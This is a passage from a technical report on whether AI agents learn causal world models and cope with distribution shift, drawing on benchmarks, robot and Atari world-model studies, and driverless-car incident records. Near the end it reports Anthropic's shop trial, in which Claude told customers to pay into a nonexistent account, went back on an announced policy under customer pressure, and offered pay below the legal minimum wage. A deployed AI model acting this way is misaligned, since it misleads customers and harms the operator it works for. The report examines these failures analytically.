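Guessing would score about 17% on prediction. Over all the tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9% and o3 averaged 27.5%, compared with 90.2% for humans. The human figure is based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, drawn from 517 participants, which the researchers chose to represent someone making an effort. Each model had one attempt, so comparing its score with the 80th percentile exaggerates the difference from a typical participant.

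The models are also old. Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra has since come close to 100%. Astra might do much better on AutumnBench too.

### Why the models did badly on AutumnBench

Some of the difference came from how people and models explored. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions to restart the environment and another eighth to wait and watch. None of the five original models used more than 7% for the two combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 environments. After a restart, people often repeated nearly the same actions with a small variation, which the models did much less. This is a good way to isolate the effect of one action.

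Limited exploration doesn't fully explain the models' low scores. While Claude 4 Sonnet was exploring, 82.5% of the environments' rules took effect at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, but it scored only about a quarter of the available points. It had seen most of the rules at work without learning enough from them to do the tasks. Models also tended to keep the rules they had inferred during exploration even when they noticed that later observations contradicted them.

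An agent can score low even if its model of the environment is correct. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had access to the true rules of every environment, and it did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. An agent that predicts the next state perfectly still needs a way to search for a long plan and to infer what is happening in a part of the grid it can't see.

Prompt wording also mattered. On a sample of eight environments, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with one intended as an improvement. The researchers describe the differences between prompts as modest, but this 20-point difference is as large as the gap between some of the models. Some of it may be due to chance, because the model attempted each problem only once.

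### Does learning the rules during the test count as a pass?

When Astra starts a new ARC-AGI-3 game, its weights contain nothing specific to that game, unless a very similar one was in its training data. By the time it wins, it has built a model of the game from what it has observed. Its success therefore shows that training gave it a way to build such a model, rather than the model itself, as it did for the small network that learned to carry out experiments by imitating an expert.

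This counts as passing the test, and for a general-purpose agent it is probably a more useful way to pass. Richens and Everitt's theorems allow the information about a changed environment to come from data collected after the change. An agent can't know the rules of a newly invented game in advance, so learning them in a few dozen moves is as good a result as can be expected. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accordingly treats ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether an agent revises its ideas as evidence comes in, and uses the older puzzles to test whether it can carry an abstraction from one task to another.

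But an agent that passes this test does so under favourable conditions. It knows from the start that the game is new, it can experiment, and its mistakes do little harm. It can undo a move, and in one of the public games the player has three lives. A hospital robot that skidded a few times before learning that the signs no longer meant anything would do well by this standard, but the hospital would consider that poor performance. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

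Many distribution shifts are unannounced. An agent that doesn't notice that a rule has changed has no reason to start experimenting, however good it is at learning new rules. AutumnBench's change-detection task comes closer to this situation, and Opus 4.6 did far worse on it than on planning, though some of the gap may be because the two tasks are scored differently. Even this task is easier than deployment, because the agent knows that a change is coming and only has to work out when.

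## Do agents with an explicit world model cope better with change?

The theorem about goals implies that a capable agent encodes a world model even without a separate component for one. A separate component could still be useful, because engineers can test, correct or replace it without changing the rest of the agent. Whether it makes the agent more robust depends on how accurate the model is and how the agent uses it.

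### How an agent uses an explicit model

LeWM is a current system from the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which predict a compact summary of the next camera image instead of the image itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe such models as having two parts. An encoder h turns the images x and actions a so far into a list of numbers z, and a predictor f estimates the next z:

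z_t = h(x up to time t, a before time t)

ẑ_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)

The agent learns and uses these parts as follows:

1. It records what happens when it takes various actions.
2. Training adjusts h and f to reduce the squared difference between the predicted z and the one that the encoder produces from the real next image. An extra term stops the encoder from giving every image the same numbers, which would make prediction trivially easy.
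3. To plan, the agent applies f repeatedly to simulate many candidate sequences of actions.
4. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
5. It carries out the start of that sequence, encodes the new image and plans again.

Planning again after each observation, known as model-predictive control, limits how much small model errors add up. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's model is wrong by 2 cm per step, always in the same direction. After 20 steps without checking its position, its prediction is off by 40 cm. If it checks after every step, each plan starts from its actual position.

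DreamerV3 uses its world model mainly during training. The model generates simulated experience, and a policy learns from it. The policy then chooses actions without using the model to plan ahead. Training alternates between collecting real data, improving the model and improving the policy.

### Why a separate model might help, and why it might not

Suppose one of the vacuum cleaner's wheels wears down, so that driving forward now also turns it left. An agent that plans as LeWM does can update f from a few minutes of driving, and its next plan will allow for the worn wheel. A system like DreamerV3 also has to retrain its policy inside the updated model, but this takes little additional real driving. An agent without a model has to relearn which actions work.

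An agent with an explicit model can also measure surprise as the difference between the predicted and the observed z. Suppose the vacuum cleaner usually predicts its distance from the wall to within 2 cm. If one reading is off by 50 cm and the next ones are normal, the sensor probably picked up a reflection, and the agent can ignore that reading and continue from its prediction. If 20 readings in a row are off, something has changed, and an agent that rejected every surprising input would discard the evidence of that change.

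The main reason for doubt is that an explicit model can learn misleading regularities from its recordings, as in the example of the shop's "expedite" button. Song and Cai measured this effect in a simulation where an agent intervened. As they strengthened the hidden variable's influence, the squared error of a predictor trained on recordings rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04.

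Planning can also make errors worse, because a planner searches for the best predicted result and so tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. If 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 better than it is, on average.

### Removing or replacing the model

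*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested how much the model contributes in robots that plan with V-JEPA models by replacing the trained predictor with an untrained one and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. In a disturbed condition called "snow", an agent using V-JEPA 2.1 closed a door in 28 of 30 attempts with the trained predictor and in none with the untrained one. With clean images and the older V-JEPA 2, the agent succeeded 28 times with the trained predictor and 27 with the untrained one.

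On clean images, the agent could close the door by greedily choosing actions that made its encoded view more like the goal, so its success there is no evidence of a world model. The result under "snow" is better evidence that learned predictions matter. But the two comparisons use different encoders, so they don't establish that the disturbance made the predictor necessary.

Song and Cai compared language-model agents with different kinds of model. Two of their tests, retail and airline, are customer-service tasks in which the agent has to use tools correctly. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

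| What the agent uses | Retail | Airline | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| Predictions based on recorded sequences | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| The true causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| Causal Compose, their full system | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

In the second row, a language model acts as the simulator, predicting what will happen from recorded sequences of events. This made the agent perform worse in two of the three tests, so an explicit model doesn't always help.

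Causal Compose did best in all three, but it does more than supply a causal graph. When the agent proposes an action, Causal Compose checks whether the action's prerequisites are met, predicts its effects, and has the agent revise it if something is missing or conflicts. It then compares the prediction with the result. Causal Compose beat an agent that had the correct graph, so these checks probably account for much of the gain.

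How the agent receives causal information also matters. Highlighting the current goal, without changing the graphs themselves, raised success on the customer-service tasks from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a graph inferred from recordings. Like the language models that learned a grid of words but mostly failed to apply it, these agents often didn't use information they had.

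Song and Cai report the clearest gains in structured tool use, but the evidence is uneven. On API-Bank, another tool-use test, a graph inferred from recordings raised the score only from 3.6% to 4.6%. Several of the customer-service scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some versions attempted only about 21 tasks, so a single task would be worth nearly 5 points. None of these comparisons changed the rules of the environment, so they measure how useful a world model is in general, not under distribution shift.

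### Good agents with inaccurate models

An agent can have an explicit model and succeed for other reasons. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different encodings, and predicting from the encoding of a state must give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding the new state. If r(s) is the encoding of state s and s′ is the state that follows action a, the second condition is:

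f(r(s), a) = r(s′)

To test how accurately world models predict, researchers gave each model a recorded sequence of actions, let it predict many steps ahead without new images, and compared its predictions with the encodings of the real images. They used three simple control tasks, including one with a pole hinged to a moving cart. DreamerV3 and a similar system, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. On the cart task, predictions from images departed from the real trajectory within 0.6 seconds. The models encoded positions well but velocities less accurately, and velocities can't be read from a single image.

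Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information of their own and compensate for errors in the explicit model. Such an agent would have two world models, an inaccurate explicit one and an implicit one that supports its behaviour. LeWM can't compensate this way because it has no separately trained policy and all its decisions depend on its predictions. In these tasks, its predictions from images weren't accurate enough for it to do well.

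The test data came from random actions, chosen to cover many situations, so DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were predicting the results of behaviour unlike their own. They may be more accurate in the situations they normally create. The test is still relevant to distribution shift, because an agent that has to change its behaviour needs accurate predictions about actions it doesn't usually take.

The researchers also planned with the cart task's true simulator and gradually added noise to its transitions. Rewards fell as the predictions got worse, although a probe could still read the state perfectly from the encoding. Probing the current state therefore can't show whether the next-state predictor works.

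### Visual world models in Pong

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested the models of five agents that learn from simulated experience. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth until one has 21 points, and an agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. After training each agent, the researchers froze its world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it, using the agent's own learning method. They then tested the new policy in the real game:

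| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The worst possible score is −21. The results come from one training run per agent, but for each of the four agents tested on all 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the games.

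The simulated games looked consistent when each agent's original policy was playing. When a different policy took over, the ball or a paddle sometimes disappeared, and the ball reversed direction for no reason. The rules of Pong stayed the same, so these models failed under a change in the player's behaviour.

A possible explanation is that during normal training, the world model only has to be useful near the current policy rather than generally accurate, and new data from the real game keep correcting it. If so, freezing the model partway through training should limit how much the policy improves. It did for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, but the effect was weaker for TWISTER, absent for Simulus and inconsistent for STORM. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains only part of the difference.

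The training objective may also give the ball too little weight. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64×64 image makes up about 0.1% of it, so a model can predict nearly every pixel correctly and still lose the ball. The researchers added a term to the objective that measures the average error in the ball's region alone. In a separate experiment, where all the models trained on the same recordings, the added term raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. The score for DIAMOND rose from −9.6 to −1.0, but the score for STORM stayed at −21. The method requires someone to know in advance which objects matter.

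### Does a causal graph make predictions more robust?

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) compared predictive models with and without a causal graph. Despite the paper's title, these models are explicit as this report uses the term, because each is a separate network that predicts the next state. The models learned from recordings of several agents coordinating, for example to open a red door and then a blue one.

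In such recordings, the agents' hidden intentions influence what they all do, so it's hard to tell which action caused a change. To weaken this connection, Ghosh made the agents act randomly some of the time. With σ between 0 and 1, the probability of action a in state s was:

P(a | s) = (1 − σ) × P_expert(a | s) + σ × P_random(a)

An algorithm then inferred a causal graph from each set of recordings. Five types of predictor used this graph to filter their inputs, and a sixth received no graph. The analysis covers 1,240 trained models and 295 datasets.

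For each dataset, Ghosh measured the errors in the inferred graph and in the models' predictions. In familiar conditions, the two were slightly negatively correlated within comparable groups of models. The correlation was near zero under a mild shift in the agents' behaviour and rose to +0.59 when the agents behaved adversarially. This looks like evidence that an accurate graph matters most under a large shift.

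But the correlation between graph errors and prediction errors was even stronger (+0.69) for the predictor that never received the graph, so the graph can't have caused the pattern. More likely, random actions improved both the graph and the predictions. As σ increased, the errors in the graph fell (correlation −0.75), and so did the prediction errors under shift (−0.48). Varied behaviour in the training data had also helped the taxi models.

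Ghosh also reports that the correlation of +0.59 fell to −0.01 after holding σ fixed. This figure is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, the models in each comparable group already had the same σ. Ghosh's direct comparison with a model without a graph is clearer evidence. Three types of graph-based predictor trained on the same data showed no significant advantage over that model, and a fourth did worse.

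A graph helped in some cases. In one test, Ghosh opened the blue door and closed the red one, a combination that couldn't occur in training. Every model predicted the doors badly, but for the agents' own states, the main graph-based model had an error of 0.03, compared with 2.37 for the model without a graph. The graph stopped mistakes about the doors from spreading to predictions about the agents. The graph-based model also had about half the error of the model without a graph when the room was longer than in training and the models could see only part of it. An incorrect graph was worse than no graph, and deliberately corrupting the graph raised the error in all six groups of environments.

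These tests are less informative about changes in the environment's rules. In one, the rules were changed so that an agent stepping into a wall reappeared on the opposite side of the room, and the models' errors stayed about the same. Ghosh treats this as nearly perfect transfer, but the average error probably stayed low because few steps ran into walls. A frozen model gives the same prediction for the same state and action under both sets of rules, so it can't be right about a step into a wall under both.

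The study also compared only predictors, and didn't test whether an agent that planned with the better predictor would act better.

### Robot simulators that show a grasp after a miss

Some companies and researchers use video models as simulators for robots. The model receives the first camera image and a sequence of movements and generates a video of the result. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared such videos with recordings of real robots and human hands making the same movements to pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. The recordings last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail.

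In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. A robot that planned with this simulator would wrongly predict that the grasp would succeed. Duan and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report how often the error occurs.

Their main measure is whether the video reaches the right physical outcome. After each attempt, a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. A second measure compares the positions of the robot and the objects with the real recording. These are the scores out of 100 on the AgiBot G2 robot:

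| Simulator | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole recording | Positions, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 |

The simulators received only the first real image, so their errors built up over the whole recording. An agent that looks again after every movement wouldn't need such long predictions, so the scores for the first 30 seconds are more relevant to planning, though they are also far from perfect.

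Following the robot's movements is also easier than predicting what they achieve. When a learned policy controlled the real robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7 for positions and IRASim scored 51.6. But their outcome scores were 57.0 and 62.2, with overlapping margins of error.

GE-Sim 2.0 had learned from an earlier AgiBot model before it was trained for this test, so familiarity may explain part of its lead. On a different robot, YAM, its overall lead over the next best simulator fell from about 20 points to 7. The training data for the two robots also differed, so Duan and colleagues caution against treating this as a controlled comparison.

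### Training a model on actions that fail

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often robot world models predict success when the robot would fail, then tried to fix the problem. Their explanation resembles causal confusion. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict the outcome from the situation alone. A gripper next to a cup is usually about to pick it up, so the model can predict a successful grasp without considering the gripper's movement.

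The CureWM method starts from recordings of successful tasks. It keeps the beginning of each recording but alters the later movements, for example by opening the gripper too early. It then carries out the altered movements to test whether the task still succeeds, and trains the model on both successes and failures. Because each altered recording in effect provides the result of an intervention, the model can learn how different actions from the same starting point change the outcome.

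They tested this on a model called Cosmos Policy, which assigns a value to the predicted result of an action. A value above 0.5 counts as predicted success. On new altered recordings of LIBERO tasks, with 484 failures and 1,196 successes, the results were:

| Training | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as successes | Chance that a success gets a higher value than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
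| More of the original data | 80% | 69% | 0.50 |
| Original data and altered actions | 30% | 62% | 0.74 |

Before it was trained on altered actions, the model predicted success more often for failures than for real successes, and its values were no better than chance at telling the two apart. The training helped a lot, but the 30% figure comes from the best of four training runs, and the other three had figures of up to 43%. The model also became somewhat more likely to reject actions that would have worked.

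Training on failures made by altering recordings separated the average values of successes and failures by 0.124, compared with 0.014 when training on the same number of failures per task collected by running the robot's policy.

The improvement transferred partially to two other sets of LIBERO tasks, but not to a third, LIBERO-10. There, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. A low rate of false successes therefore shows accurate prediction only if the rate of false alarms is also low.

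In a task where a real robot arm had to move a cup, a video model trained only on successes generated results that looked like successes for 27 of 30 failed attempts. After CureWM, that number fell to 10 in one trained model and 12 in another.

Better predictions didn't make the robot better at its ordinary tasks. Across the four sets of LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 96.8% with more of the original data and 96.6% with CureWM. In another simulation, training on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. These tests used ordinary conditions, where the original policy already worked well, so they don't show whether the repaired model would help after a shift.

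### Models that an agent can rewrite, and plans for expected changes

*Memento 3* (2026) describes a language-model agent that keeps written rules for its environment and turns them into a program. In Pong, the agent uses recent images to estimate what it can't see directly, such as the ball's speed, then runs the program to predict the result of each possible move. It revises the rules as new evidence comes in. After a shift, such an agent could correct a single rule if it worked out which one was wrong, while a neural network would need more training.

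If a model keeps its mechanisms separate, an agent can also plan for a change before it happens, by representing the change as an intervention. Suppose a hospital robot can take a short route in 2 minutes or a long one in 4. A door on the short route is normally open, but if it is shut, the robot has to turn back and the trip takes 12 minutes. The robot can simulate do(door = shut) without changing anything else in its model. If p is the probability that the door is shut, the short route takes 2 × (1 − p) + 12 × p minutes on average, so the robot should take the long route when p is above 20%.

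To make this calculation, the robot's model must include the door and predict correctly what happens when it is shut. If the door was open in every training recording, a next-state predictor trained on those recordings may not represent it separately from the background. The robot would then have to learn about the door another way, such as from a floor plan, from an engineer or by encountering the door when it is shut.

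## What deployed systems have done outside their usual conditions

A robot may encounter a closed door for the first time after it has been deployed. When a deployed agent fails, the records show that such a failure can happen and what its consequences were. They rarely show how often the agent handled the same situation well, because people seldom report uneventful trips. They also may not show which part of the agent failed, and most of the evidence usually comes from the company that built the agent.

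Suppose the hospital robot skids on a wet floor. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Its world model is wrong. The robot detects the water but predicts that its wheels will grip as they do on a dry floor.
- Its perception is wrong. There is water under the sensor, but the sensor reads dry.
- It lacks information. The water is around a corner, and nobody has told the robot about it.
- Its engineers gave it an unsuitable rule, such as never stopping in front of a lift.

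Only the first explanation means the robot hasn't learned the relevant causal structure. Driverless cars provide the best-documented cases, because their operators have to report crashes and safety defects to regulators.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal. She walked through the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A car with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

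Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. It traced the second movement to a series of errors:

1. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software lost track of her position and placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
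2. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's rules then called for the car to pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But the edge of that lane had the wrong label on the car's map, so the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place.

On this account, the causes were bad perception, wrong information in the map and a fallback rule that made both errors dangerous. Recognising the object as a person wouldn't have changed the response, because the rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

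Drawing on the same documents, safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car also lacked an accurate model of the scene after the collision. It had tracked a woman until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, but once the tracking failed, it behaved as if she were no longer there. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, but its software never identified the cause of the difference.

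Koopman also points to an earlier failure that looks more like missing causal structure. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predictions for her and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision between them. The software predicted where each would go but didn't consider that they might collide or what would happen if they did. The public documents don't establish whether the prediction system couldn't represent such a collision or the planning system never checked for one.

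The documents also leave it unclear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. According to Exponent's summary, the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman, citing a calculation in the body of Exponent's report, writes that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have prevented any contact. She was then 21.5 feet away, and the car was moving at 18.4 mph. A car braking at 0.8 g needs about 14 feet to stop from that speed, which leaves only roughly a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to respond.

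Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions would be expected over that distance, and Cruise was unlikely to discover the problem through ordinary driving. It changed the collision software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation. This repair works whichever explanation of the deeper cause is right.

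Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move aside quickly because of public criticism of robotaxis that had blocked streets.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo's cars blocked traffic by stopping during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cut affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights at major intersections. The cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

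The cars had a suitable rule for this situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but with so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

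Delays grow quickly once cars request help faster than remote staff can answer. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 60, the queue reaches 200 cars after ten minutes, and the next car waits five minutes. Each car is at a dark traffic light like those it has crossed before, but more cars are requesting help at once.

Two other explanations are plausible. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with remote staff. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. All three problems could have occurred on the same evening.

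Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. After this one, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. On Waymo's account, the main causes were therefore a fallback rule that didn't suit a large fleet and a lack of information about the regional outage. The 7,000 successful crossings are unusually good evidence that the cars could handle dark lights. But Waymo didn't publish how many crossings went badly, so the success rate is unknown.

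### Two ways to pass a school bus

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. The cars stopped or slowed down correctly, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo explains that its cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule then required the car to move.

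The shift happened inside the car, where an old rule began to receive different predictions, while the buses and the law stayed the same. Replacing an explicit predictor can cause trouble like this because other components may depend on its old behaviour in undocumented ways. It is unclear from the filing whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones. They could have been better on average and still have triggered the rule at the wrong time.

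Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since August, according to Good Morning America. The two counts measure different things, since a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

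Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, but for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

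A list of traffic violations would show the same event in both periods, even though a rule acted on a new prediction in the first and a person gave the car false information in the second. The investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause or explained why the car needed to ask a person. Its perception may have been uncertain, or Waymo's rules may have required a confirmation.

### Water on a fast road

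A case from April 2026 comes closer to a test of causal knowledge. An unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because driving into deep water can make a car lose control.

The car detected the water, so its perception did not fail completely, but it may have misjudged the depth, which is hard to see from above. Or it may have estimated the depth correctly but wrongly predicted how the water would affect its movement, which would be a gap in its causal knowledge. Its rules may also have discouraged stopping on a fast road, where another vehicle might hit it from behind.

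The filing describes the fault as specific to "higher speed roadways". This somewhat favours the third explanation, because a higher speed limit does not make water of a given depth easier to cross. But a faster car has less time to examine the water, so the fault may still be an error of perception.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This protects passengers but doesn't improve how the car handles a flood. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

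### Good averages and rare failures

These failures come from a fleet with a very good overall safety record. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer causing any reported injury, regardless of fault.

Waymo reports on its safety page that, over about 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo's cars and 58 for human drivers. For crashes in which an airbag inflated, the implied numbers are about 78 and 435. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are large.

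An average over so many miles can hide complete failure under a rare condition. Suppose some condition arose once every 10 million miles and caused a serious crash every time. Over 271 million miles, it would add about 27 crashes to the existing 3, and the total of 30 would still be only about half the human figure.

These statistics leave out many failures. A car that blocks a street or illegally passes a school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless there is a crash. The safety figures show that Waymo's cars cope well with their usual mix of situations, including many minor changes in conditions, but not whether they would cope with a particular change.

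### Simulating a flood

Waymo simulates events that its fleet has rarely or never encountered, to prepare for them. Its simulator, the Waymo World Model, is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained the simulator further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that Waymo's driving software receives the kinds of input it would get on the road.

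Engineers can control Waymo's simulator by describing a scene in words, rearranging the roads and other road users, or changing how the simulated car drives. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The simulator can also start from a recorded drive and estimate what would have happened if the car had taken a different route.

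When Waymo announced the simulator in February 2026, it presented it as a way to prepare for rare events but didn't say how much it improves driving. About two months later, the car drove into the flooded road. This doesn't prove that the simulations were useless, because Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it used simulated floods to train or test the software involved, and standing water in a cul-de-sac is quite different from water across a fast road.

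How accurate the simulator has to be depends on its purpose. To test whether the car notices an elephant, it mainly needs to produce a realistic elephant. To teach the car how deep water affects steering, it has to predict those effects correctly, which realistic images don't guarantee. If a simulated car always came out of the water safely, more practice would teach the driving software that deep water is safe to drive through. The robot simulators that showed a successful grasp after a miss made the same kind of error.

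An imperfect simulator could still help engineers find problems. If the simulated car does something strange near a flood, they can investigate on a test track. "What if" simulations are more demanding. Waymo's example is testing whether a car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the other drivers would have reacted, which isn't in the recording of the original drive.

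### A language model runs a shop

Language-model agents also meet unusual conditions in deployment, although the records are less detailed than those for cars. In 2025, Anthropic published accounts of two phases of *Project Vend*, in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through a chat program. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, helped set up the trial and did the physical work.

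In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees. When somebody pointed out that they made up nearly all of its customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

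A lack of causal knowledge does not easily explain the discounts, because the agent could describe the problem correctly. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. The agent may have lost money on the metal cubes simply because it quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database, better web tools and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a second agent acted as its manager. The shop then largely stopped losing money. Anthropic considered the required checks one of the most useful changes and the manager much less useful.

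The agent still made mistakes when customers proposed something unusual. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone told it that a 1958 US law prohibits such contracts. It also offered to pay a security guard less than California's minimum wage. It could have looked up the law in both cases, but the required checks covered only prices and delivery.

The model, the tools and the procedures all changed between the two phases, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. A better model may have predicted the consequences of its prices more accurately, or an equally capable model may have done better once it could see its costs.

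## How to design and read a test under shift

A designed test can change one thing at a time, whereas several things changed between the two phases of Anthropic's shop. The test's result still needs interpretation, because an agent can fail despite having a good causal model or pass without one.

A hypothetical agent answers customers' questions for an online shop. It has learned from logs in which every order is marked "paid" shortly before its parcel leaves. One day it tells a customer that a paid order is on its way, but the parcel is still in the warehouse. Song and Cai mention a similar case, in which an agent accurately learns that shipment follows payment but predicts the wrong result when it changes the payment itself.

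### Explanations for a failure

The agent may have mistaken a regularity for a cause. There are at least four other explanations, each with a control that can rule it out:

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't perceive the change | Its input leaves out the field that shows where a payment came from | Ask it to report the field; if it can't, repair the input and repeat the test |
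| It couldn't know that anything had changed | The altered payment looks like any other | Repeat the test with a notice that describes the change but not the consequences |
| It planned badly | It predicts that the parcel will stay, but reassures the customer anyway | Ask for the prediction separately, or supply the correct one and see whether the action improves |
| Nobody prompted or tuned it to use what it had learned | It can explain what releases parcels if someone asks | Try better prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning |

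An agent that couldn't know about a change differs from one that didn't check for it. In the simulated iPhone tasks of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, the agent could discover the hidden rules by looking around. Repeating such a task with the rules in the prompt would show whether the agent can apply them.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models in simulated multi-agent worlds, tests GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 190 decision points with and without a manual. The manual combines the rules of the simulation with regularities from 447 other worlds, so any gain from the manual could come from either.

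The test environment can also be at fault, especially if a language model simulates it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reduced this risk by fixing the result of each action in advance and hiding the scoring rules from the simulator.

### Explanations for a pass

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
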